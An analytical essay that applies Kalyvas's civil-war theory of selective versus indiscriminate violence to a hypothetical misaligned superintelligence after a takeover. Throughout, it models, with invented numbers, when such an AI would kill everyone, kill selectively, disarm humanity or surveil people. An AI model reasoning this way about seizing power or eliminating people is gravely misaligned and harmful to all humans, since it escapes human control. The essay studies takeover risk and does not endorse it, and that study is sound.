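# Would a superintelligence kill selectively or kill everyone? The cost of telling threats from non-threats

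## Why killing selectively costs more than killing indiscriminately

In selective violence, an attacker chooses individual victims using information about what each has done or is likely to do. In indiscriminate violence, the attacker chooses victims because they belong to a group or live in a place, regardless of what each has done. Political scientists who study civil war use this distinction to explain why armed groups kill so many people who never worked against them, and why they often continue after their own officers have warned that it helps the enemy. One influential explanation is that finding the right people takes far more resources than attacking a whole village.

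Some researchers worry about a misaligned superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, including strategy and technology, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If such a system seized effectively all power from humans, it might face the same choice between selective and indiscriminate killing. It might kill only the people who could still threaten it, or it might kill everyone without trying to identify threats, which is blanket elimination, the extreme case of indiscriminate violence. Human armies have made this kind of choice with too little information. A superintelligence might have the information it needs and might also be able to kill everyone with almost no effort or resources, so it isn't obvious that reasoning from civil wars applies.

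The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004) that indiscriminate violence emerges because it takes far fewer resources than selective violence. He developed this claim into a general theory in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), where he distinguishes the two kinds of violence by the level at which the attacker decides guilt (p. 142). A selective attacker tries to establish what a particular person did, while an indiscriminate attacker assigns guilt by association. For example, after a German soldier died in occupied Athens, a German patrol went to the spot, arrested the first fifty people who walked down the street, and shot them.

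"Selective" and "indiscriminate" describe how victims are chosen, not how many there are. By one estimate, the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, selectively assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years. Indiscriminate attackers usually follow some rough criterion, typically location, rather than killing at random. In the early 1980s, for example, the Guatemalan army would destroy one village and leave its neighbour alone, depending on where it thought the guerrillas had support.

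### The identification problem

An armed actor has an identification problem when it cannot easily tell who in a population is working against it. Kalyvas (pages 89 to 91) describes this as a basic feature of irregular war, the kind without front lines. Fighters live among civilians and look like them. A Pakistani officer in Bangladesh complained that a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start working like a farmer. The neighbours may know who he is but keep quiet out of sympathy or fear, and sometimes even they can't identify spies and clandestine agents. An American officer patrolling an Afghan village reckoned that two people in ten wanted to kill him and that his job was to identify them.

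Finding enemies who hide among civilians can take enormous resources. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made any contact with insurgents. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. In 1993 MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, revealed that it spent 44 percent of its budget on the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, which then had around six hundred fighters. Rebels have the same problem, since informers and government agents also hide among civilians, but it hurts governments more because the weaker side is the one that hides.

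### What it takes to pick people out

The book makes the cost argument in a single paragraph on page 165. An army needs a complex and costly infrastructure to identify, locate and "neutralize" enemies one by one, and most governments facing a rebellion soon find that they don't have it. The next chapter, on where information comes from, shows more clearly where the money and people go.

Captured documents and photographs take technical skill to obtain and are hard to interpret. Torture tends to produce false confessions, and Kalyvas judges that using it regularly takes a large apparatus of its own. The most common source of information, and probably the most effective, is people who denounce their neighbours. This is dangerous, because the victim's family can denounce the informer to the other side. People therefore talk only where an army has enough control to protect them afterwards, which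 requires soldiers to stay in the area. General Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, said that permanent garrisons in every district would have helped his troops identify subversives but would have taken millions of men. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had just under 1,700 men to secure 43,000 square miles containing over 1,500 villages and collective farms, and only 300 of those men actively hunted partisans.

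An army also has to judge the information it receives, because people use denunciations to settle private grudges against debtors, romantic rivals or a neighbour who insulted their sister. It can't check everything, but it has to avoid blatant mistakes, or people will stop believing that innocence protects them. The checking can be elaborate. When the Germans came to the small Greek town of Ermioni in June 1944, eighty residents formed an assembly to decide whether to hand over fifteen people. They voted by secret ballot to deport more than half of them. The result surprised everyone, so they set up a smaller committee to reconsider, and it went to the local capital for advice.

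All of this is part of the cost of discrimination, which covers the resources an armed actor needs to tell threats from non-threats and act only on the threats. The actor has to collect information, judge it, and reach the right people. Indiscriminate violence avoids most of this cost. The German Central Command was open about this when it told its commanders in the Soviet Union to keep order "not by demanding more forces, but by applying suitable draconian measures."

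An army that cannot find the guilty may instead punish people connected with them, hoping that those people will restrain the guilty or give them up. In March 1944 the Germans announced in occupied Greece that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone arrested the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could show that they had actively discouraged the attack. This approach relies on the victims' neighbours, who know who is who, to identify the guilty, so it only works if those neighbours are alive and frightened.

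### The price of one dead rebel

Kalyvas supports the claim that selective violence is expensive with estimates of what it cost to kill a single rebel in three wars. In a footnote on page 165, he puts the cost at £10,000 in Kenya, where Britain fought the Mau Mau uprising in the 1950s, more than $200,000 in Malaya, where Britain fought a communist insurgency from 1948 to 1960, and $373,000 in Vietnam. He doesn't say which costs these estimates include.

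Official totals allow a rough check. For Kenya, a written answer in Hansard (1958), the record of the British Parliament, lists emergency spending by year, with estimates for the last two years, and another in Hansard (1959) lists the Mau Mau dead. For Malaya, *The Malayan Emergency in Retrospect* (Komer, 1972), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives spending and casualties. For Vietnam, the nearest equivalent is two Pentagon totals for all of Indochina, published in Time's *The Staggering Cost of the War in Indochina*.

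| War | Estimate in Kalyvas, per rebel killed | Total spending | Rebels killed | Spending divided by killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | £10,000 | £55.4 million | 10,540 | about £5,250 |
| Malaya | over $200,000 | US$722 million | 6,710 | about US$108,000 |
| Vietnam | $373,000 | US$108 billion (all Indochina) | 932,793 | about US$116,000 |

The averages are between a third and a little over half of the estimates. An exact match would be surprising, since the budgets omit some costs and any overcount of enemy dead lowers the average. The $200,000 estimate for Malaya may also be in Malayan dollars, which were then worth about 33 American cents each. If so, it is very close to total spending divided by the number of insurgents who were killed, were captured or surrendered, though that could be a coincidence. The averages are still close enough to the estimates to suggest that someone calculated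 the original estimates by dividing the cost of an entire war by the number of enemy dead.

If so, the totals don't isolate the cost of telling threats from non-threats, because they also include barracks, air raids and much else. In Malaya, Komer writes, the great bulk of resources went on protecting populated areas and cutting the guerrillas off from food and recruits, which included resettling half a million people. The police Special Branch, which supplied most of the intelligence, was small. Protection seems to be what gets people to talk, so part of the spending on it should also count as a cost of identifying threats, but the totals don't show how much.

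None of these sources estimates the cost of killing a rebel indiscriminately, but there are hints that it would not have been low. The highest of the three estimates comes from Vietnam, where the United States relied heavily on bombs and shells. Time put the bombs dropped on South Vietnam alone, the country America was defending, at 3.1 million tons. The estimate for Malaya, where the British made comparatively little use of aircraft and artillery, is lower. Indiscriminate violence costs little per person killed and needs little information and few trained staff, but it may be very expensive per rebel killed.

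In Vietnam, an American adviser in one province remarked that his side had fired half a million dollars' worth of howitzer shells in a month at targets nobody had observed, while the province's whole budget for gathering intelligence was $300. Some of the money spent on shells, which was over 1,600 times the intelligence budget, could have bought informers, so the anecdote doesn't prove that selection costs too much. Kalyvas treats it as an example of "institutional distortions" rather than cost, which seems right. South Vietnamese officers could seem aggressive by shelling without running any risk, while those who went out and took losses might lose their commands. American advisers rotated home after six months or a year, about when they had begun to understand the place.

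The argument depends less on the numbers than it appears to. It rests mainly on the shortage of troops and information that armies faced, and on orders like the German one that offered brutality as a substitute for both. This is decent evidence that killing selectively took a lot of resources, but it doesn't show how many times more it took than killing indiscriminately.

### Why the saving does not last

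Indiscriminate violence takes fewer resources than selective violence. Kalyvas thinks this can explain why indiscriminate violence starts but not why it continues, because it makes enemies. He states without qualification that it is counterproductive in civil war (Proposition 2, p. 144), and he explains how on pages 153 to 160.

A threat deters people only if obeying makes them safer. When an army shoots whoever it finds, a villager who obeys is in nearly as much danger as one who rebels. He may be in more, because people with links to the rebels know they are at risk and leave in time. A Greek villager recalled that the men who worked with the partisans slept outside the village at night, so the Germans who raided it caught the men who had thought they had no reason to hide. In El Salvador, most of the pre-war inhabitants of El Mozote had left before the army's massacre there in 1981, several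 dozen of them to join one side or the other. The soldiers killed those who had stayed and joined neither side.

When killing is indiscriminate, rebels can offer people the protection they badly want. Joining a rebellion is normally dangerous, so each person would rather let others do it, but that reluctance disappears once staying at home is just as dangerous. Anger also pushes people to rebel, though Kalyvas adds that it produces armed resistance only where some organisation exists to make use of it. Armed leftists in Argentina tried to provoke the army into terrorising the public, expecting a revolution to follow. The army did terrorise the public, but it also destroyed the leftists, and people had no other organisation to turn to.

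He rightly calls Proposition 2 a conjecture, because no one has made controlled comparisons of wars with and without indiscriminate violence, and a few detailed studies found that such violence sometimes worked better than people generally assume. His evidence is a very large number of cases in which officers, rebels and villagers all gave the same account of its effects. He expects governments to notice these effects eventually and gradually shift towards selective violence as a war goes on.

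The Argentine case suggests the exception, which he works out on page 167. He assumes that civilians side with whoever keeps them safest. If the rebels can protect civilians, indiscriminate violence by the government drives civilians to the rebels, while selective violence leaves the outcome open. If the rebels can't protect anyone, civilians side with the government whichever kind of violence it uses. "Costly discrimination can be dispensed with when insurgents are weak," he concludes. Guatemala is his leading example. Civilians there helped the guerrillas at first, but the army's massacres showed that the guerrillas could not defend them, so the civilians had no choice but to defect.

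A large advantage in power makes discrimination less necessary, but it also makes it easier. In *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) reviewed later research that tested his theory on the West Bank and Gaza, Vietnam and a Colombian city. In all three places, the stronger side killed selectively even in areas where, according to the theory, it should have lacked informers. It could interrogate people, use defectors from the other side, or extract information by threatening collective punishment. The theory alone doesn't settle which of the two effects is stronger.

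### Greece in 1941 and in 1943–44

The book's best test of the weak-opponent prediction is a comparison on page 168. In October 1941 a newly formed partisan group in northern Greece killed some German soldiers. German troops burned two villages, Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 male inhabitants.

It worked, and resistance in the region faded over the winter. The Germans let men from the surrounding villages form militias, which set up watch posts to keep the partisans out and deny them supplies. The militias sometimes caught partisans and handed them over. One man was hanged after his cousin's husband denounced him. Kalyvas interviewed a woman from a neighbouring village whose uncle had led the partisan group and whose father was among the men the Germans shot. She said that the people of Kerdilia blamed her uncle for the massacre and would have skinned him alive if they had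 found him.

In 1943 and 1944 the German army was still using reprisals in the same country, but they failed. A German field commander reported in the spring of 1944 that they were having no noticeable effect because the army never stayed to control the places it had punished. On this account, the difference was that the partisans now had a real organisation that governed towns, offered civilians some protection and punished collaborators selectively. In April 1944, villagers at Malandreni asked for an ambush to be cancelled because they feared German reprisals. A regional Communist official refused, saying that the Germans had burned many other villages and that those villages had joined the partisans.

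Other things also changed between 1941 and 1944, above all Germany's prospects in the war, which a Greek villager choosing sides would have considered. But German reprisals failed in Yugoslavia in 1941, the same year they succeeded in northern Greece, and the Yugoslav resistance was already strong. That makes the strength of the rebels a better explanation than the date. This comparison still covers only three cases, and the later Greek record isn't uniform. One internal Communist document admitted that the people of one village had supported the party until the Germans destroyed the village, and then turned against the party.

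The 1941 massacre succeeded by frightening the survivors in nearby villages into finding the partisans. The killing itself had not removed the partisans, and the Germans still couldn't identify them.

### Control and extermination

The theory covers only actors that want to control a population. In *Concepts*, the opening chapter of his book, Kalyvas distinguishes violence meant to control people from violence meant to exterminate them, and he excludes genocide and mass deportation as different phenomena (pp. 26–31). One test is whether the attacker intends to govern the people it is attacking. Another practical sign is whether they can surrender. In many civil wars, rebels who surrender get amnesty, while in a genocide surrender only brings death sooner. "Coercion fails if it merely destroys the subject whose compliance is sought," Kalyvas writes. He acknowledges that some real cases cross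 the line, citing Darfur, in Sudan, where a campaign that began as "counterinsurgency on the cheap" became close to extermination.

This reasoning would not fully apply to a superintelligence. If it could watch everyone with almost no effort, it could easily identify its enemies and would lose the original reason for indiscriminate violence. But it might also be so much stronger than its opponents that nobody could protect anyone from it, and Kalyvas expects selective killing to become unnecessary under that condition. When indiscriminate killing has backfired, it has always been because survivors had another side to join, and killing everyone would leave no survivors. The theory also would not apply to a system that had no use for human obedience. If killing only the threats and killing everyone both took almost no effort, it is unclear what would decide between them.

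## The two options compared when surveillance and killing both become cheap

A superintelligence that had seized power and wanted to be safe from people could choose between killing selectively and killing everyone by comparing how much it would lose under each option. The two sums below are a simple tally of those losses, not a published model. Each loss is a fraction of what the superintelligence could gain over its whole future, so a loss of 1 means losing everything.

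Cost of selective killing = wNT + kn + h + r_s D

Cost of blanket elimination = F + r_b D + V

- w is the cost of watching one person for a year, N is the number of people, and T is the number of years.
- n is the number of threats the agent finds, and k is the cost of acting on each.
- h is what the agent gives up to keep everyone else alive, for example by leaving Earth habitable.
- D is the damage people would do if they succeeded against the agent, and r_s is the chance that they succeed even though it is watching them.
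- F is the cost of carrying out the elimination.
- r_b is the chance of the same damage when the agent tries to kill everyone, because the attempt fails, people resist, or some survive.
- V is whatever living people are worth to the agent for any reason, including their work, a trade with someone who wants them alive, or a slight preference for not killing them.

D could be very large. Soares (2023) points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might stand no chance against the first, but the second could be a serious rival to it.

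### Four combinations of prices

An army in a civil war finds both surveillance and mass killing difficult, so it does something smaller, such as burning the villages it suspects. It also wants people to obey it, which makes V large. An early AI system with few robots and little industry of its own might be in a similar position.

If only surveillance becomes easy, selective killing is clearly the better option for the agent. It can find its enemies, while killing everyone would still take a lot of resources or be dangerous. It would spare most people even if they were worth nothing to it, provided that it could reach the enemies it had found.

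If only killing becomes easy, the army's reasoning applies in its most extreme form. An agent that had a pathogen capable of killing everyone, but couldn't see what people were doing in private, would kill everyone unless V was large or the attempt was risky. Soares seems to have something like this in mind. In a footnote, he writes that taking people apart for materials sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could catch them making a rival superintelligence while they tried to subvert the system. He gives no figures for the difficulty of either.

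In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, the legal scholar Brennan-Marquez argues that greater capability makes it easier both to eliminate a threat and to avoid one, so we can't tell from capability alone which the agent will choose. He imagines that humans suddenly acquire a technology that can kill whole schools of jellyfish. If it also let a diver kill only the jellyfish that got in the way, people would probably do that and leave the rest alone.

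This is right about capability, but Brennan-Marquez draws a stronger conclusion from it. He expects relations between humans and AI to resemble relations between species, which mostly ignore or avoid each other. But jellyfish can't build anything that would replace humanity, so D is close to zero for them, and humans have little reason to make even a small effort to get rid of them all. A superintelligence may have more reason to worry about humans.

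### What remains when the prices are near zero

If w, k and F are all effectively zero, the agent spares people only if

h + (r_s − r_b)D < V

The comparison no longer includes the resources needed to gather information. The agent compares what people are worth to it with the resources needed to keep them alive plus the extra risk of leaving them alive. That extra risk, r_s − r_b, is the risk gap.

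The table illustrates this with invented numbers. D is 1, so the agent would lose its whole future if a threat succeeded, and h is one billionth.

| Risk gap | V | h plus the risk gap | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 millionth | 11 billionths | Spares people |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 millionth | about 1 thousandth | Kills everyone |
| None | 0 | 1 billionth | Kills everyone |
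| Elimination is riskier by 1 in 100 million | 0 | minus 9 billionths | Spares people |

When V is one millionth, the decision changes at a risk gap of just under one in a million. When V is zero and the risks are equal, people die because of h alone, however small it is. Yudkowsky (2024) makes this argument about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He calculates that leaving Earth its share of the Sun's light would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of a superintelligence's income. That is like asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send the money.

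In the last row of the table, an agent with no regard for people would still leave them alive if trying to kill them were more dangerous than leaving them alone. This would require people to be able to hurt it if attacked but unlikely to do so otherwise.

Replying to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious inconvenience from humans well below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. At the least favourable end of each estimate, an AI that spared people would lose about two billionths of its resources. A V of three billionths would then be enough to save them, even if killing them took no resources and carried no risk. Christiano concludes that even tiny preferences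 about human survival, in either direction, would matter more than the resources.

That conclusion follows if his estimate of the risk is right, but the risk is the hardest part to estimate. If he were wrong by a factor of a thousand, the required V would rise from billionths to about a millionth.

### What "nearly free" leaves out

The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, so one billionth of them is about four galaxies. An agent that always had a use for more galaxies would give up those four only if it valued living people more than anything it could do with them. If extra galaxies became less and less useful to the agent, giving up four would matter much less, so the same h could be trivial to one agent and significant to another.

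Risk works in the same way. If D is the agent's whole future, a one in a million chance of disaster is an expected loss of a millionth of that future, which is a thousand times the invented value of h. Differences in risk too small for any human government to measure would therefore outweigh the resources needed to keep people alive. The agent would also have to estimate r_b for something that had never happened and that it could not rehearse. It might do this far better than a human, but it isn't obvious that its estimate would be accurate to within one in a million.

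F can also be "nearly free" and still be much larger than h. If h is a billionth and F is a millionth, F is a thousand times larger, so with equal risks the agent would save resources by leaving people alone.

The sums also treat watching and risk as separate, although the agent watches to reduce risk. As watching took fewer resources, the agent would do more of it, until more information no longer helped. The remaining r_s would come from threats that information can't remove, such as a plan nobody has thought of yet or an attack that happens too quickly to stop.

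Easily obtained information would still matter if the danger came from a small number of people. Suppose the remaining risk of one in 100 million came entirely from 10,000 people, each with a one in a trillion chance of ruining the agent. If V is one millionth, split equally among eight billion people, each person is worth about one part in eight quadrillion. The risk from each of the 10,000 is then thousands of times greater than that person's value, so the agent would kill them and spare everyone else.

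When selective killing takes no resources and V is small, an agent with good information can judge everyone individually and still kill a very large number of people. If nearly everyone were above the threshold, selective killing would have nearly the same result as killing everyone.

### One payment against many

Elimination would use the agent's resources once, but surveillance would use them for as long as people were dangerous. Suppose that watching everyone takes one trillionth of the agent's future each year. The total would reach a billionth after a thousand years, which equals h, and a millionth after a million years, which uses up all of V.

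Risk also accumulates, so an annual chance of disaster of one in ten billion becomes about one in a million over 10,000 years. But most of the risk in killing everyone comes during the attempt and shortly afterwards, unless survivors are hiding somewhere.

*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) presents an economic model of a similar choice, in which two countries with competing claims to a resource first arm and then either fight or settle. War can be destructive and ends trade between them, but it also locks in the winner's gains and removes the cost of arming in future. Peace allows trade, but the countries have to keep renegotiating under the threat of war. The cost of the war corresponds to F, the cost of staying armed to wNT, and the lost trade to V. The paper also describes earlier research in which peace can break down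 because today's winner gains an advantage in every later conflict. In the extreme case, the winner eliminates its rival and never has to arm again.

Comparing the one-time effort of killing everyone with the repeated effort of surveillance can mislead, though, because people may not stay dangerous forever. A rival superintelligence built on Earth could be disastrous for an agent that had only just taken over. If the agent had already spread to thousands of other stars, the same rival might threaten only a small part of what it had. D would fall, and the agent could watch people less or stop watching them. T might then be decades or centuries rather than millions of years.

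Impatience makes permanent surveillance less of a burden and makes the agent more likely to kill people. An agent that discounts the future by 1 percent a year would count the resources needed for permanent surveillance as about a hundred times one year's use. In the example above, that is only a ten-billionth of everything. But keeping people alive may also delay the agent's industrial expansion. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month. At the same 1 percent rate, a month's delay would lose the agent about eight ten-thousandths of everything, hundreds of times more than the invented V.

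Elimination is also irreversible, so an agent that might later want something from people has a reason to wait before killing them. Brennan-Marquez thinks the chance that people will become useful might be enough to make an AI keep them. V should include that chance. But waiting also gives people time to cause trouble, so it only makes sense while r_s stays very low.

### Agents that do not add up the costs

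So far the agent has acted on differences of a few billionths, but Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out extremely small priorities, even ones that take very few resources, when these have little to do with whatever else they are doing. An AI might slightly prefer that people survive and never act on that preference. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely. He adds that an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to act on small priorities than people are.

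Whether people survived would then depend on what the agent was doing for other reasons. They would probably die if it was covering Earth with factories, even if it never decided to kill them, but they might live if it was busy elsewhere.

Some agents might never weigh people's lives against resources. One reply to Soares suggests that an AI trained on human culture could learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, including humans, without caring much about humans in particular. Such an agent would leave people alone even when killing them would leave it with more resources, at least until they posed a serious danger.

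Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, worries about the opposite failure. He argues that when current AI systems defy humans, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. A future system might likewise decide to kill everyone, even if doing so was very harmful and risky for itself. Estimating h or r_b would not help in that case. This worry seems reasonable for the first systems capable of mass killing, but it is less convincing for a system that has taken over the world and kept control, since that would take a lot of competent planning.

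### Several agents

If several AI systems shared power and were competing, h could be far larger. Starting its expansion a few days late makes almost no difference to what a single agent eventually gets, but in a race the delay could let a rival take the resources first. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If sparing people made a competing agent lose 1 percent of its future, V would have to be ten thousand times larger than in the table.

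Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. In his economic model, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people wants something they own, such as zinc for making paperclips. If it takes too much, people flee to a rival system and it loses their future output, so it restrains itself. People fare worse if one system has a monopoly and they can't leave, but a patient monopolist still lets them keep some of what they make so that there is more to take later. Even a system with no lasting stake in humanity has to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, because it can't steal them and people could threaten to produce only enough to live on.

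The two arguments rest on different assumptions about what the agents compete for. Thompson's agents want what people produce, so living people are valuable to them, whereas people are mostly an obstacle to agents competing for materials and energy. Thompson's argument would be stronger if there were goods that a superintelligence couldn't produce more efficiently without humans, but it is hard to think of many.

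Evidence from human conflicts also suggests that low labour productivity is dangerous. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when groups in conflict commit mass killings and tests the model on data about countries and ethnic groups. The model predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources are lucrative and labour is unproductive. A world in which machines did all the useful work would be an extreme version of this, but governments and superintelligences differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence.

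Having several agents also makes elimination riskier for the one that attempts it. An agent that wanted people alive might defend them, or might take the killing as a sign of how the killer would treat other AIs. Either response would raise r_b. But one agent might be enough to kill everyone, so humanity's survival would require all of them to leave people alone.

### Policies between the two

An agent would have more than two options. Some of the alternatives need very little information about individuals:

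- It could ignore people until someone caused trouble and then deal with that person, as the divers do with jellyfish. This would save most of the cost of watching, but it would be reckless if the first successful attack could be fatal.
- It could take away everyone's means of doing harm without finding out who was dangerous. It might seize weapons, laboratories, chip factories and data centres, and hold humanity at a low level of technology. Soares mentions an outcome of this kind but thinks it unlikely.
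- It could let people keep modern technology but build controls into every computer and robot, so that nobody could use one to make a rival.
- It could kill by category, for example everyone trained in AI research. This would be ordinary indiscriminate violence on a larger scale, and it would miss anyone who learned the subject later.
- It could move people into shelters and use the rest of Earth for something else, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as software might cost about a trillionth of the agent's resources, compared with something under a billionth for preserving Earth.
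- It could kill almost everyone and keep a small group. It could even keep only genetic data and archives from which to restore humanity later, a possibility that comes up in the discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*.

Disarming everyone looks like the most serious alternative to killing everyone. The agent would not have to tell threats from non-threats or kill anyone. It could watch chip factories and laboratories, which are far fewer than people and harder to hide. Many people might still die if it also took away the electricity, medicine and supply chains that keep them alive.

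Levin doubts that there are many stable outcomes between sparing nearly everyone and killing everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He puts only an 8 percent chance on a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people. This is a good objection to policies that kill billions and leave the rest able to fight. It has less force against disarmament by an agent already in full control, since that could leave nearly everyone alive and unable to resist.

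These alternatives make it easier for people to survive because elimination has to be better for the agent than whichever of them uses the fewest resources, not just better than watching everyone on an intact Earth. If the agent could safely keep people using a trillionth of its resources, it would need to value them only slightly more than that. But if it valued them at nothing and elimination was no riskier, even a trillionth would be too much. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will probably survive without power, but only if AIs care at least slightly about human welfare.

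## Three views of what a superintelligence would do

Few people who write about AI takeover try to estimate all of these costs. They usually focus on the one they think is decisive. Some think a superintelligence with enough power and information could safely leave nearly everyone alone. Soares and Yudkowsky think killing everyone would still be easier than watching everyone. Christiano and Greenblatt doubt that this comparison matters much for a powerful AI, because they expect its industry to kill people anyway unless the AI has some reason to prevent that.

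### Power and information make it safe to spare people

The historical support for sparing people comes from how wars change over time. Kalyvas proposes that armed groups "gradually move from indiscriminate to selective violence" (Hypothesis 1, p. 169). Once an army's leaders notice that burning villages creates enemies, he expects them to find the money and local allies they need to target individuals, and to restrain officers who shell villages to advance their careers.

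The German occupation of Greece is a hard test, because almost everything pushed the Germans towards indiscriminate killing. Their ideology encouraged it, they were losing a total war, and they were holding much of Europe with very few troops. In December 1943 they killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in a wave of reprisals. New orders then required commanders to seize the person who had carried out an attack. Reprisals became a second choice, allowed only if they seemed likely to prevent further attacks. Junior officers lost the authority to order them, and division commanders needed clearance from the commander who administered the territory.

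The army never fully carried out these orders, and officers on the spot usually still made the decision. The bigger change was in who did the killing. The Security Battalions, Greek auxiliaries with access to local information, grew very quickly in the spring and summer of 1944. According to Greek memoirs, the auxiliaries, unlike the Germans, attacked the homes of families whose men were guerrillas or sympathisers.

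The United States went further in Vietnam. After years of bombing and shelling villages, it turned to the Phoenix programme, which aimed to kill, jail or frighten into defecting the members of the Vietcong organisation "person by person". According to one American memoir, by 1971 whom the Americans killed mattered far more than how many. A CIA operative claimed that they had the names of 75 percent of the key Vietcong cadres, but he had an interest in making the programme look good, and the names were of little use until someone found the people. Kalyvas also warns that armies did not necessarily hit the right people when they became more selective.

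Rebels provide better evidence that information matters. They usually know the local people better than the government does, and they kill indiscriminately less often. When they do kill indiscriminately, it tends to be where they lack information, such as in cities the government controls. The same group therefore behaves differently depending on what it knows, although it also depends less on the goodwill of people in those cities.

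Kalyvas's hypothesis is about people fighting over the obedience of other people, so applying it to a superintelligence is an inference, and only part of it applies. The armies in his cases became selective partly because they had learned which people were threats and partly because killing the wrong people was hurting their own side. A superintelligence might have that information from the start, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to hurt it in return.

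Backlash alone can make a group more selective. During the Chinese civil war, Communist rebels murdered landed gentry simply for being gentry. This drove rival gentry families to ally, and they took very effective revenge because they could easily find out whom to punish. The party then forbade indiscriminate killing because it had learned how its enemies would react, without necessarily learning which of the gentry were dangerous.

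A remark by Kalyvas on page 171 comes closer to supporting the case for sparing people. He suggests that persistent indiscriminate violence is a sign of weakness, because the groups that keep using it lack the administration that selective killing requires. He also raises the possibility that some campaigns to wipe out ethnic groups result from the collapse of states. A superintelligence that had taken over the world would be very far from a failed state. But Kalyvas offers the remark as an implication of his theory and doesn't test it there.

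*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* reaches a similar conclusion without using the history of war. It starts with the species that people drive to extinction today, which tend to be hard to preserve. Someone has to notice that the species is in trouble, many people have to coordinate to protect it, and some may have to put up with the damage it does. A mature superintelligence could easily notice and coordinate. If it were so far ahead that people could never hurt it, it wouldn't have to put up with any damage either.

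The essay then argues that the machinery to keep people safe, and to keep everyone else safe from them, would use only a fraction of the matter and energy given to the people themselves. A superintelligence willing to give people enough to live on would therefore need only a little more to make the arrangement secure.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the same argument about guards. Even several superintelligent AI guards per person would use little energy compared with what people's own bodies need. The guards would be copies of systems that an AI society already used everywhere else, so it wouldn't have to invent a special way of controlling humans.

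The essay also explains why people might be safe from exploitation. Factory-farmed animals suffer because the process that harms them produces something people want, and conquerors have often mistreated populations for the same reason. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour and so no reason to force people to work. Thompson's AI, by contrast, holds back because it wants what people produce. If it wanted nothing from them, it would have no reason to exploit them, but it would also lose his reason for keeping them alive.

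This is a good argument that a powerful enough AI would have little to fear from sparing people, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them. The author accepts this and writes in a reply that the argument doesn't work without at least minimal regard for humanity. In the essay, the author expects such regard because developers train AI systems on human writing and may partly succeed in giving them human values. People probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were completely safe and took almost nothing. An AI trained on what people write might come to treat humanity the same way.

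One commenter calls survival without power a very fragile balance, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out and one that valued them a little more would share power with them. The range in between may be wider than that. If keeping people alive took a billionth of the AI's resources and real power-sharing began at 1 percent, the share it was willing to give people could vary by a factor of ten million and they would still survive without power.

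The argument's more serious limitation is that it covers only an AI with an overwhelming advantage. The author thinks the danger lies in the period before AIs have one, and that this period could be long. The first AIs able to develop technology without human help might oppose building anything smarter, because they couldn't be sure it would share their goals. They might then spend decades alongside people who had capable AIs of their own, and the two sides could come into conflict while neither was safe from the other.

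### Killing everyone is easier than watching everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares asks what an AI would do if it were indifferent to people. He first argues that the AI could use the energy in living things, and that the Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. He thinks taking these resources would be enough to kill everyone, but he adds a separate argument about security.

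The danger for the AI is that people would build a rival superintelligence. The first AI could make everything it built robust against a rival, or it could watch people closely enough to stop them from building one. Soares thinks taking people apart would be easier than either.

Soares asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" If his AI relied on monitoring, it would have to catch every serious attempt to build a rival for as long as people had the means to try, even as they worked to subvert the monitoring. A tax office's monitoring can be less reliable, because the office can miss a lot of fraud and still collect most of the tax.

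His argument rests on two premises. One is that controlling people who are resisting is harder than killing them, which seems plausible for most controllers. The other is that the AI gets nothing from people's survival. If it did get something, it might accept the extra trouble of watching them, as people accept the trouble of keeping pets. An indifferent AI would choose killing even if it were only slightly easier.

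The argument also leaves out disarmament. One commenter suggests that the AI could destroy human technology instead, since eight billion people without it couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The difficulty of monitoring therefore isn't enough to show that the AI would exterminate humanity.

The security argument also appears in *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the general position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. MIRI compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces and limits the opponent's options because this helps it win, not out of hatred. MIRI argues that a superintelligence pursuing a goal in the physical world would likewise treat anything that might interfere as a threat, including people, since they could build a rival. MIRI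 expects a superintelligence that "has an easy way to eliminate all rivals" to use it.

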